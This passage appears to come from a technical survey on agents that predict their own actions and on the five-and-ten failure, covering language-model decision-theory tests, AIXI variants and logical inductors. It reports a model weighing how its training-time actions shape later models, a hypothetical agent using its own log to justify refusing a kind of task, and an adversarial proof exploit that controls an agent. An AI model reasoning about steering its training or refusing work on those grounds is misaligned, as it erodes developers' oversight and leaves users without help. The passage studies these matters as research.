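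### Starting from the desired result

Some agents work backwards. The Decision Transformer, a design that Douglas and colleagues studied, learns from sequences of situations, actions and rewards. To act, it takes a high reward as given and generates the action most likely to have gone with it. The agent doesn't estimate the options one by one, but Bayes' rule shows what it does implicitly. With R for "the reward arrives",

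Pr(a | R) = Pr(a) × Pr(R | a) / Pr(R).

The first factor, Pr(a), is the model's prediction of which action comes next, before it takes the reward into account. So under this method, the agent's choice depends directly on its prediction of what it will do.

To see the effect, change the two-bill problem so that taking the ten always earns the reward and taking the five earns it half the time. A model that has learned from agents who took the five 99% of the time gives the ten a probability of

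0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 0.02.

The model takes the five 98% of the time, even though its estimates for the ten and the five, 1 and ½, are exactly right. Its expectation about what it will do affects the choice directly rather than through the estimates, so the result is closer to habit. It isn't a five-and-ten failure, because the estimate of the ten isn't distorted.

The second factor, Pr(R | a), is conditioned on the agent's own action, so it can be distorted in the same way as in the prize-or-frog problem. Ortega and colleagues add that choosing a goal is itself an action. Conditioning a model on "I got the prize" leads it to a false conclusion about the boxes before it has opened either one.

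Most current language-model agents don't take a reward as an input. But telling a model to answer as a leading expert would is a looser version of that method, because the prompt requests the text such a person would have produced.

### Simulating what follows

A planner can also use its model to simulate each option several steps ahead, average the results, and choose the next action with the best average. The simulation has to include the planner's own later actions, so the planner needs a model of itself. Theorists have worked out idealised versions of such planners, but a card game devised by Douglas and colleagues is enough to show the weakness of this approach.

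A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Starting with a heart earns a reward of 1 with probability ½, whatever the player does afterwards. Starting with a diamond earns 1 if the player also chooses diamonds in the other two rounds, and nothing otherwise. The best strategy is to choose three diamonds, which always earns 1.

Suppose the planner's model was learned from people playing at random. The planner then predicts random play after the first card, so it values starting with a diamond at ½ × ½ = ¼ and starting with a heart at ½. It plays a heart. But if it had started with a diamond, it would have compared its options again in the second and third rounds, found each time that only another diamond could lead to a win, and won. The estimate of ¼ is wrong because the planner would not play at random after a diamond, and the error persists because the planner never starts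 with one.

This comes closest of the four ways of choosing to a real five-and-ten failure, because a self-prediction lowers the estimate of the better option and the agent takes the worse one. However, that self-prediction is wrong and concerns later moves, whereas the one in the five-and-ten problem is correct and concerns the present move. Intervention doesn't help here either, because even if the first card is set from outside, the second and third still depend on the model's prediction of how the player behaves. To avoid this failure, the planner has to simulate its later moves with the same method it will use to choose them, which can take far more computation.

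Douglas and colleagues designed the game for models that start from the desired result. Such a model plays a diamond first a third of the time, because a third of the random players who won had started with one. They call this predictor-policy incoherence, meaning that the model acts as if a less competent player will make its later moves. Current agents mostly overrate themselves instead, at least on programming tasks. In the experiments on long tasks, they were too confident that they would succeed.

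Further training on its own successful games fixes the card player. After the first round, it always follows a diamond with two more, so diamond openings win every time, while heart openings win half the time. Each further round doubles the odds of a diamond opening, raising its probability from ⅓ to ½, ⅔, ⅘ and so on. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeating this leads to an optimal policy in any game with a fixed number of steps and a reward that is either given at the end or not at all. But the proof assumes that the model starts by giving every action some probability. The planner above always takes the option with the higher estimate, so it would never open with a diamond, and training on its own games would teach it nothing about diamond openings.

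Douglas and colleagues trained a model with 2.7 million parameters on every possible tic-tac-toe game. They then had it generate winning moves against a random opponent and trained it on the games it had played. When it went first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds. But its measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63, so a more accurate self-model can't explain the better play.

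This remedy resembles how developers already turn predictors into assistants, since reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs. Both problems should therefore be milder in current agents than in the raw predictors they came from, except with options that training has made very rare.

### Comparing options in writing

An agent that reasons in writing estimates an option's value by continuing a sentence such as "if I take the ten" with whatever its training makes likely. It might use the number on the bill, which amounts to intervention because the estimate doesn't depend on any facts about the agent. Or it might consider what circumstances would lead it to take the ten, which amounts to conditioning. A language model can do either, so reasoning in writing doesn't by itself settle whether premise 3 is true.

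A language-model agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill seems very unlikely to fail, because it can just compare the numbers. The danger is greater when the payoff is unclear and the agent can consult a record of its past actions. For example, an agent whose log shows that it has always declined a certain kind of task could write that if it ever accepted one, it would probably have misread its instructions, so accepting would end badly. This is the same reasoning as in the malfunction case, but written in words. A written forecast of the agent's action can also influence its choice directly, without the agent first estimating how each option would turn out.

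To find out which kind of reasoning a model uses, researchers give it problems where the two kinds lead to different answers. The standard one is Newcomb's problem, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes in its usual form. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a highly accurate predictor has predicted that the agent will take only the opaque box, and is empty otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

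If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that conditions on its choice, as evidential decision theory recommends, expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing. An agent that intervenes on its choice, as causal decision theory recommends, treats the contents of the box as fixed, so it calculates that taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, created DTBench, the largest set of decision-theory questions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes it as 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions, most of them by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have a right answer, such as what a given theory recommends, and the other 130 ask what the model itself favours. Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), found that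 more capable models lean more towards evidential decision theory. Oesterheld and colleagues had reported the same trend earlier.

One-boxing is weak evidence that models increasingly satisfy premise 3, because evidential decision theory is only one of several theories that recommend it. A better test is the Smoking Lesion, a problem in which a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone who enjoys smoking will abstain if they simply condition on their choice, because smoking is a sign of the lesion, but will smoke if they treat the choice as an intervention. The malfunction case has the same structure, since a hidden fault makes the agent more likely to take the ten and also causes the damage. An agent that reasons well about the lesion should therefore value the ten correctly.

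*every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a forum post from early 2026, reports an informal test of seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven one-boxed in Newcomb's problem, and the six that answered the Smoking Lesion all chose to smoke. This pattern fits functional decision theory, under which an agent counts a correlation only if it runs through the agent's own decision procedure. It also fits a careful version of evidential decision theory, in which the agent has already noticed its urge to smoke and learns nothing more about the lesion from acting on it. Under either theory, an agent would not treat the possibility of a rare hardware fault as a reason against taking the ten.

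The test used very few prompts, and both puzzles are famous enough for a model to know the favoured answers. The models' responses to a change in the payoffs suggest that they weren't applying one theory consistently. When the prize fell from a million dollars to $1,001, conditioning with a 99% accurate predictor gave an expected payoff of about $991 for one box and $1,010 for both. DeepSeek and Grok both calculated figures close to these, but DeepSeek switched to two boxes while Grok stayed with one.

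Emery Cooper, commenting on Claude Opus 4.7's answers to questions about its attitudes, noted that the model chose the equivalent of not smoking in one less familiar version of the Smoking Lesion. A single question doesn't establish a tendency, but this kind of reasoning would make an agent undervalue the ten.

### Playing against a similar agent

Kundu and colleagues tested models in a situation that working agents could encounter. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after reading a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was to them. With no mention of similarity, all but the oldest model, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. As the score rose, six of the nine went from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, even 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time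 at a score of 80%, but not at all at the highest scores.

In their written reasoning, many of the models treated their own choice as evidence of what the other player would do. They took the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and used it to calculate expected payoffs. GPT 5.4 mini instead tended to treat the other player's choice as fixed. When a second model sorted the reasoning by type, self-interest mattered throughout and concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent.

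Other results fit less well with careful conditioning. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that came from random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the score as measuring differences rather than similarities. The cooperation rates are rough because they come from only ten samples for each decision.

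Premise 3 requires both that the agent condition on its own choice and that its prediction of that choice affect the estimate. A formal model by Kundu and colleagues shows how the prediction could have this effect. The agent starts from a baseline, such as both players defecting, and considers a change. The other player makes the same change with probability b and otherwise stays at the baseline.

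Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 2, a lone defector gets 4, a lone cooperator gets 0, and b is 0.6. If the baseline is defection, the agent values defecting at 2 and cooperating at 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so it defects. If the baseline is cooperation, it values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8, so it cooperates. An agent that uses its own expected choice as the baseline would therefore defect because it expects to defect. It would value cooperation at 1.8, whereas an agent that expects to cooperate would value it at 3.

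When the models in the experiment considered the possibility that the other player would not match them, their baseline was usually that it would defect, as standard game theory recommends. Their estimates depended on which action they were considering, but not on which action they expected to take. The experiment didn't ask the models to predict their choices before making them, so it can't show whether such a prediction would have changed the estimates.

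In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, unprompted, how its actions in training might shape later models. This reasoning doesn't depend on conditioning, because training on an action can cause a later model to behave differently. An agent that evaluates its actions only as interventions would therefore consider that effect too, even though it wouldn't treat its present action as evidence of anything it doesn't cause.

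## Theoretical agents that predict their own actions

Observers cannot easily tell whether a language model's prediction of its own choice affects how it values its options. Theorists can avoid this difficulty by defining an agent with a self-model, specifying how it uses that model, and proving what follows. Most of these idealized agents would need unlimited computing power. When one of them chooses badly, the cause is its beliefs, because it reasons from them perfectly.

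### AIXI and Self-AIXI

Most of this work builds on AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a formal standard for general intelligence. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more prior probability, and updates by Bayes' rule as observations and rewards arrive. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. AIXI has no model of itself. It treats its actions as inputs from outside the world, like a player's button presses in a video game, and its hypotheses assign probabilities only to the resulting observations and rewards.

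In 2023, Catt and colleagues gave AIXI a self-model. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has separate beliefs about its environment and its own policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. For each available action, it estimates the total reward from taking that action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Self-prediction therefore replaces most of the planning. As the agent learns to predict that it will always pick the action that looks best one step ahead, its estimates start to account for those later choices. Looking one step ahead then amounts to looking two steps ahead, then three, and so on. Under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI ends up choosing as well as AIXI.

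Catt and colleagues assume that the agent's real policy is among those it considers. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that Catt and colleagues did not construct a set of policies with this property. Wyeth and colleagues construct one using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how a program will behave, even if the program can consult the same device. An ordinary predictor would be wrong about a program that does the opposite of whatever it predicts. A reflective oracle can answer such a program at random, which makes the program's behaviour random too, and so consistent with the oracle's answer. An agent with this oracle can have correct beliefs about its own policy without running a copy of itself. No computer can implement the oracle exactly, although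 a program can approximate some versions of it ever more closely.

Another assumption, called "sensibly off-policy", limits how much the self-model can underestimate how well the agent will do after an unusual action. Douglas and colleagues' card player violates this assumption because its forecast is right after a heart but far too low after a diamond. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that the assumption also fails for the universal priors that AIXI-style agents use.

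Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about its policy only from its actions, and its beliefs about the environment only from its observations and rewards. Noticing that it always takes the five therefore changes its beliefs about itself but not about the ten. Its self-model can still distort its estimate of an action's value, but only by mispredicting what the agent would do afterwards.

### One model for actions and observations

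A language model predicts actions and observations with a single network, so a closer theoretical counterpart would use a single model for both. Such an agent needs a rule for evaluating its options. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out the possible rules for agents that make many decisions in a row. They found one natural rule for agents that intervene on their actions and two for agents that condition on them. A conditioning agent can treat either its next action alone or its whole plan as evidence.

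An agent that conditions on its whole plan can choose differently from one that conditions only on its next action. In one example, a parasite makes people fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and it may later meet a kitten. An agent that conditions on its whole plan reasons that it would not pet the kitten, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An agent that conditions only on its next action draws no such conclusion before it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor. An agent that intervenes makes the same choice whether it considers its whole plan or only its next action, because it does not treat an intervention as evidence.

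Both conditioning rules work only if every action has a positive probability. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the agent's model to leave some doubt about what the agent will do, even though they assume that its policy is deterministic. This doubt lets the agent consider its alternatives, but it also makes the model slightly wrong about the agent.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied the most direct way of putting AIXI inside its own world model. Their agent, joint AIXI, treats its history of actions and observations as one sequence and predicts it with a universal distribution, which gives some weight to every program and more to simpler ones. It evaluates an action by conditioning on it, so each action shifts the weights of its hypotheses about the world.

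Joint AIXI is not one of its own hypotheses, because its choices are harder to compute than any hypothesis it considers. Bayesian learning has strong guarantees when the truth is among the hypotheses, but they don't apply here. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assumed the worst case, in which the agent's actions could be any sequence, even one designed to mislead it.

Their negative result concerns an environment almost as simple as the choice between the two bills, with two actions, 0 and 1, and a reward that always equals the action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident of this rule, even though every reward it has received fits it. The original AIXI learns the rule whatever actions it takes.

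The probabilities in a universal distribution can add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. If the agent rescales them to add up to one, its predictions become reliable in every deterministic, computable environment, whatever actions it takes. It is not known whether this extends to environments with randomness, or how joint AIXI would fare under its own policy, which may never produce the misleading sequences.

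Even the positive result does not rule out a five-and-ten failure, because it covers only predictions about the actions the agent takes. An agent that always takes the five will become sure that taking it yields five, but the result does not constrain the agent's estimate of what taking the ten would yield.

### Embedded Bayesian agents

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also predict their actions and observations with one model, but they can include themselves among their hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a "universe", λ, that gives probabilities both for what the agent does and for what it observes. The agent starts with a weight w(λ) for each universe and updates the weights twice per round:

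After acting: w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

After observing: w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a)

Here h is the history so far, a is the action, e is what the agent then observes (including its reward), and ρ is the weighted average of all the universes' predictions. The self-model is ρ(a | h), and the model of the environment is ρ(e | h, a). The agent has *coupled beliefs*, meaning that its own action can change its beliefs about the environment, because of the first update.

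The most idealized of these agents looks for the policy that does best according to its model of the environment, and never consults its self-model when choosing. This seems to respect the rule on which Levi and Joyce agree, that a prediction of one's choice should not affect the value of one's options. But the same universes supply both models, so the prediction still affects the estimate. If the agent cares only about the current round, its estimate for the ten is

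An agent that predicts its own actions can value taking the ten as V(ten) = Σ w(λ | h) λ(ten | h) × (expected payoff of the ten in λ) / Σ w(λ | h) λ(ten | h), where both sums run over the agent's hypotheses λ, w(λ | h) is the weight it gives λ after history h, and λ(ten | h) is the probability under λ that it takes the ten.

A universe counts towards this estimate in proportion to how likely the agent is to take the ten in it. If the agent never takes the ten in the actual universe, λ(ten | h) is zero there, and that universe drops out of both sums. The estimate then depends only on universes the agent is not in, even if the agent is almost certain which universe it is in.

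If the agent took the ten in none of the universes, the estimate would be 0/0. The framework therefore requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that ρ gives a positive probability to every possible history and action. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement. But suppose the agent takes the ten only in that universe, where payoffs are equally likely to be 0, 1, 5 or 10 dollars. The agent will then value the ten at 4 dollars, whatever the ten actually pays, and take the five.

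The framework's "grain of truth" condition is that the agent's prior gives positive weight to the actual universe, including the agent itself. If this condition holds, the agent's predictions of the whole future, including its own actions, converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, so premise 1 of the argument holds in the long run. The condition is hard to meet because the prior has to include the agent's policy, which itself depends on the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs agents that meet it, using reflective oracles or a similar device, but no computer could run them.

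### How an accurate self-prediction can accompany a bad choice

The convergence theorem does not rule out a five-and-ten failure, because it covers only the predictions that the agent's experience can test. An agent that always takes the five can correctly predict that it will take the five and get 5 dollars. Its belief about what the ten pays is an *off-path belief*, a belief about an action it does not take, so it can be wrong even when all the agent's tested predictions are correct.

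Proposition 4.29 in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* concerns a kind of equilibrium in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, and nothing that actually happens contradicts those beliefs. The proposition states that for any environment and any deterministic policies, however bad, some set of beliefs makes those policies an equilibrium.

Such beliefs are easy to construct for the two bills. In a series of models, the agent takes the five and gets 5 dollars with probability 1 − ε, and takes the ten and gets nothing with probability ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, the prediction that the agent will take the five and get 5 dollars becomes exactly right, while the expected payoff from taking the ten stays at zero. The agent therefore takes the five and never sees evidence against its belief about the ten. This is a *dogmatic belief*, an off-path belief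 so pessimistic that the agent never tests it.

The second half of the proposition proves the same result for agents without a self-model, which have beliefs only about their environment. They too can be convinced that any departure from their habits will end in disaster. The proposition therefore shows that accurate self-prediction doesn't prevent bad choices, but it doesn't show that self-prediction causes them.

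The result also shows only which beliefs are possible, not how likely an agent is to acquire them, and it requires the agent to be unsure about payoffs. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that agents with separate beliefs who play the same game repeatedly, know their own payoffs and see every move come close to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain by changing only their own behaviour. Their theorem also requires the grain of truth. An agent that can read the numbers on two bills, and knows that it will receive what it takes, likewise knows its payoffs, so it can't hold a dogmatic belief about the ten.

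### Does uncertainty about oneself replace logical counterfactuals?

A deterministic program produces only one output for a given input, so asking what would have happened if it had produced another requires a logical counterfactual. Nobody has a satisfactory mathematical account of logical counterfactuals. The spurious proof is an example of what can go wrong when an agent uses ordinary logic instead.

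*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers a way to avoid the problem. Its agents don't know which universe they are in, and so don't know which policy they are running. When such an agent considers taking the ten, it estimates how well things go in the universes it still considers possible where it does so. It doesn't have to imagine its own program doing something the program can't do. The agent chooses as if its action determined which universe it is in.

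This makes the question meaningful. Every quantity in the calculation is an ordinary conditional probability, and the grain of uncertainty ensures that it is defined. The agent also does not need the material conditional that the spurious proof relies on.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces an undefined counterfactual with a well-defined one, but does much less to make it correct. The agent estimates the value of taking the ten from universes where an agent with its history takes it, and nothing guarantees that the ten has the same payoff there as in the actual universe. The better the agent predicts its own actions, the less weight those universes have and the fewer chances it gets to correct its beliefs about them. The paper also warns that while an agent with separate beliefs about itself and the world can be dogmatic only about the world, an agent with coupled beliefs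 can also treat departing from its policy as strong evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

### An example with two worlds

A small example shows how an agent could come to undervalue the ten by observing its own actions. The agent considers two possible worlds, and taking the five pays 5 dollars in both.

- In World A, which has a prior probability of ¼, the ten pays nothing and the agent takes the five 99% of the time.
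- In World B, which has a prior probability of ¾, the ten pays 10 dollars and the agent takes the five 90% of the time.

With coupled beliefs, taking the ten is evidence for World B, where the agent does so more often. At the start, the agent values the ten at

10 × (0.75 × 0.1) / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.01) ≈ 9.68 dollars.

Each five the agent takes is evidence for World A and multiplies the odds of World A against World B by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. Given that the agent takes the ten next, those odds start at 1 to 30, so after n fives in a row, the ten starts to look worse than the five once 1.1ⁿ is greater than 30. This happens after 36 fives, even though the agent has never taken the ten.

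An agent with separate beliefs, such as Self-AIXI, would not change its estimate. The five pays the same in both worlds, so receiving 5 dollars isn't evidence for one over the other. The expected value of taking the ten stays at 0.75 × 10 = 7.50 dollars.

Whether intervention solves the problem depends on which actions the agent treats as interventions. Under the causal rule of Everitt and colleagues, the agent intervenes only on its next action and still treats its past actions as evidence. Such an agent does worse here than one that conditions on all its actions, because taking the ten no longer counts as favorable evidence that could offset the unfavorable evidence from its past actions.

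| Fives in a row | Conditions on past and next actions | Conditions on past actions, intervenes on the next | Separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9.68 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 12 | $9.05 | $4.89 | $7.50 |
| 36 | $4.93 | $0.88 | $7.50 |
| 50 | $2.04 | $0.25 | $7.50 |

The example doesn't explain why the agent took the five 36 times, and this gap matters for real agents. An agent that values the ten at 9.68 dollars would take it in the first round, see what it pays, and never fall into the five-and-ten problem. Something other than the agent's own comparison of the bills must have led it to take the fives. It might have followed instructions, or acted from a trained habit, before it started to compare.

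An agent that plans ahead would also stay willing to try the ten for longer, because trying it once could lead the agent to earn more in every later round. With 100 rounds left, it would still be willing to try the ten after 84 fives in a row, but not after 85. The incentive to explore is weaker when a mistake is expensive. If the ten cost the agent 1,000 dollars in World A, the same planner would stop being willing to try it after 29 fives. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* similarly warns that ordinary Bayesian curiosity often can't overcome a belief in a catastrophe.

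A stronger remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. Wyeth and colleagues use it to show that agents in an unknown game eventually each play almost as well as they could against the others. Their agents update their beliefs about the environment only on what they observe. With separate beliefs, an agent in the two-world example would pick World B three times out of four, so it would soon try the ten.

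Thompson sampling can fail with coupled beliefs. After 36 fives, the agent gives World B a probability of about 9%. If it draws World A and takes another five, it counts that five as further evidence for World A, so its chance of drawing World B next time falls. Because this chance keeps shrinking, an agent that draws afresh in every round has a probability of about 35% of never trying the ten. The agent took that latest five because of a random draw, but it mistakenly updates as if the five reflected the habits it has in World A or World B. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves adapting Thompson sampling to coupled beliefs for future work.

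### When habits are good evidence

An agent should sometimes learn about the world from its own behaviour. Suppose developers trained the agent in the world where it now works, and the training discouraged it from taking worthless bills. Its reluctance to take the ten would then be evidence about the ten that the agent can't get from its memory. Similarly, a person who feels uneasy about a food may have good reason to avoid it, even if they have forgotten the meal that made them ill.

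*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that coupled beliefs predict an agent's actions and observations at least as well as separate ones, on average over the universes the agent considers possible, weighted by its prior. It also gives an example where coupling helps. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Neither agent knows that the other is a copy, but each gives this some prior probability.

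Suppose each agent's prior that the other is a copy of it is 10%, and that an unrelated player would defect in any given round with probability ½. Both agents defect at first. Each time their moves match, they become more confident that they are copies, and after four rounds of mutual defection each gives this a probability of 64%. Cooperating now looks better than defecting, because the other agent will probably do the same, so both cooperate from then on. An agent that ignored its own moves as evidence would keep defecting and get half as much per round.

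The copies are right to treat their actions as evidence because they run the same program. In general, an agent's habit is evidence about a payoff if the process that produced the habit depended on that payoff. Training on real outcomes can meet this condition, as can advice from someone who has tried the ten, but an instruction from someone who knew nothing about the bills does not. If such an instruction produced the 36 fives, they were equally likely in both worlds, and the agent's estimate should not have changed.

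A habit also stops being evidence once the agent's own estimate sustains it. In the two-world example, an agent that cares only about the current round takes the five a 37th time because it values the ten at 4.93 dollars. It would have done so in either world, so it learns nothing new from that choice. An agent that understood this would stop lowering its estimate, but it would still value the ten at 4.93 dollars and keep taking the five, because understanding why it takes the five doesn't reveal what the ten is worth. To avoid this, the agent has to know why it acted as it did in the first 36 rounds, and a log of its choices alone doesn't contain that information.

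### Self-knowledge in logical inductors

Logical inductors, the betting markets behind the learning form, show that an agent can have detailed self-knowledge and still learn to take the ten. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) introduced them and proved that they learn to estimate their own current probabilities accurately. For example, consider the claim that an inductor's current probability for some statement is between 0.6 and 0.7. The inductor gives this claim a probability close to 1 if it is clearly true, and close to 0 if it is clearly false. Both the margin that counts as "clearly" and the remaining error shrink towards zero over time.

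The margin prevents a paradox that exact self-knowledge would cause. For example, a sentence could mean "the inductor's current probability for this sentence is below 0.5". If the inductor knew its own probability exactly, it would know whether the sentence was true, and would have to change that probability. Instead, its probability for such sentences approaches 0.5, and it remains uncertain whether that probability is above or below 0.5.

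The agent with two bills is not near such a borderline, because the hostile trader keeps the two prices far apart. The market can therefore predict which price is higher and which bill the agent will take. The agent predicts its own choice accurately and still takes the five. The accurate prediction even helps the trader, which can rely on never having to pay for its false bets.

Exploration removes this protection. Suppose the agent takes the other bill in 1% of rounds, on a schedule the market can't predict. The bets on the ten then count about once every 100 rounds. If the trader has been selling a contract for 0.1 that pays out the utility of the ten, it has to pay 1 and loses 0.9. A trader with a fortune of 9 can afford ten such losses, so it lasts about 1,000 rounds. Traders who bet that the ten is worth 1 take its money and its influence over the price. Once the price of the ten rises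 above that of the five, the agent switches to the ten.

The agent still predicts its own behavior accurately after the change. The market now correctly predicts that the agent will take the ten in 99% of rounds, though it can't predict which rounds will be the exceptions. The experiments also cost little, since the agent averages $9.95 a round, compared with $5.05 while it still preferred the five. The security-guard objection to exploration doesn't apply to two bills with fixed payoffs.

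## Self-predictions that bring about the action they predict

According to premise 4, nothing corrects the agent's bad estimate of the ten. This can happen when the agent's prediction influences its choice. An agent that expects to take the five may take it for that reason, so its prediction comes true and it doesn't find out what the ten is worth. If it took the ten despite its prediction, it would find out and could correct its estimate.

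### Two accurate predictions

A prediction is *self-consistent* if it comes true when the agent holds it. The malfunction example has two such predictions. There, a 0.09% chance of taking the ten by malfunction makes the agent value it below the five once it is more than 99.82% sure of taking the five. Suppose it predicts its choice, uses the prediction to estimate the ten, and takes whichever bill looks better:

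| Predicted chance of taking the five | Estimated payoff of the ten | Bill the agent takes | Does the prediction come true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.90% | $1.00 | Five | Yes |
| 99% | $9.10 | Ten | No |
| 50% | $9.98 | Ten | No |
| 1% | $9.99 | Ten | Yes |

"I will almost surely take the five" and "I will almost surely take the ten" both come true. The predictions in between don't last. An agent that is 99% sure of taking the five takes the ten, and will expect the five less next time. (At exactly 99.82% the bills look equally good, so a third prediction could come true if the agent broke the tie at just the right rate, but the slightest change would upset it.)

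Training the self-model for accuracy can't favor either prediction, because it compares what the agent predicted with what it did, and both predictions match the resulting action almost perfectly. The agent that takes the five earns about half as much, but this doesn't affect its accuracy score.

An agent's training history could determine which prediction it ends up with. The bad range in this example is narrow, from 99.82% to 99.91%, with malfunctions accounting for the remaining 0.09%. An agent that starts with an even chance of taking each bill will value the ten at $9.98, take it, and come to predict that it will take the ten. An agent that first learned to imitate people who always took the five could start inside the bad range and stay there. If a malfunction cost $1,000, the bad range would start at about 82%, and many more starting points would lead to the five.

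Enough exploration removes the bad prediction. If an agent takes the ten at random in 1% of rounds, an accurate prediction can give the five at most a 99% chance, so the agent values the ten accurately enough to prefer it. With the 1,000-dollar malfunction, the agent would have to take the ten at random in more than 18% of rounds.

Whether outside information helps depends on what the agent is wrong about. If it doesn't know what the ten pays, someone who has taken the ten can tell it. In the malfunction example, the agent already knows that taking the ten on purpose pays 10 dollars, but it needs to know that it isn't malfunctioning. A hardware check that cut the chance of a malfunction to 0.001% would raise the threshold to 99.998%, which would make the bad prediction harder to reach but not impossible.

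### Agents that obey proofs about themselves

An agent could also follow a prediction without estimating any payoffs. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes an agent that takes an action whenever it proves that it will. If the agent knows this about itself, it can prove "if it is provable that I take the five, then I take the five". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that it takes the five, so it takes the five.

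The same argument works for any action, so an adversary who presents the right proof first can make the agent do anything. Casper uses the five-and-ten problem as an illustration, but this agent takes the five because it follows the proof, without forming a low estimate of the ten.

Casper argues that even a highly intelligent system could have a weakness like this, because it would rarely matter in ordinary situations. People might use it to control the system. But the weakness might not last, because a system that understood it could correct it or build a successor without it.

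The remedy is for the agent to be willing to defy a proof about its own action, as in playing chicken with the universe. But Casper also describes Troll Bridge, a problem that such an agent can still face. The agent can swim across a river, which is worth 0, or cross a bridge, which is worth 1 if the bridge holds. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses without believing that crossing has a positive expected value.

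Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then expect crossing to go badly, so if it crossed anyway, the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it. The agent never crosses, however unlikely an explosion seemed beforehand. Unlike the obedient agent, it gives the better action a low estimate, and its own reasoning sustains that estimate. One proposed solution lets the agent's view of what would happen if it crossed differ from what it can prove about crossing.

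### Choosing which true prediction to announce

If either of two predictions would come true once announced, a predictor can determine what the agent does by choosing which one to announce, and it will be right either way. Suppose a predictor can foresee the agent's deliberate choices but not its malfunctions, and it announces that the agent will take the five. If the agent trusts the announcement enough, it concludes that it would take the ten only if it malfunctioned, so it takes the five. If the predictor had announced that the agent would take the ten, that prediction would also have come true.

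This works only if the agent trusts the predictor a great deal. If the agent still gives itself a 1% chance of taking the ten on purpose, it values the ten at $9.17 and takes it, so the announcement is false. With a $1,000 malfunction, much less trust would be enough. In either case, rewarding the predictor for accuracy does not favor the announcement that is better for the agent.

People can make a prediction come true in a similar way. In an experiment from *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants made the same kind of choice five times. After each round they learned what an AI had predicted, what they had chosen and what they had won. The accuracy of the predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants changed their behaviour, while the AI's method stayed the same. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might conclude that the AI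 was good at predicting people.

### Payoffs that depend on the agent's uncertainty

In some problems, an agent cannot both predict its own action accurately and reliably choose well. Lê Nguyên Hoang proves this in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, which treats an agent as two systems, one that forms beliefs and one that decides.

The agent must choose one of *n* boxes. A predictor has the same information as the belief system, so it can compute the probability that the belief system assigns to each choice. It goes through the boxes in order, puts a prize in the first one whose probability is at most 1/*n*, and leaves the others empty. There is always such a box, because the probabilities add up to one.

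The belief system can work out which box contains the prize, but it assigns a probability of at most 1/*n* to the agent choosing that box. It therefore expects a bad choice with a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n*. Suppose there are two boxes, and it assigns a probability of 90% to the agent choosing box 1. The prize is then in box 2. If it changes its prediction to 90% for box 2, the prize is in box 1 instead. A prediction that the agent will almost surely choose the box with the prize can therefore never be self-consistent.

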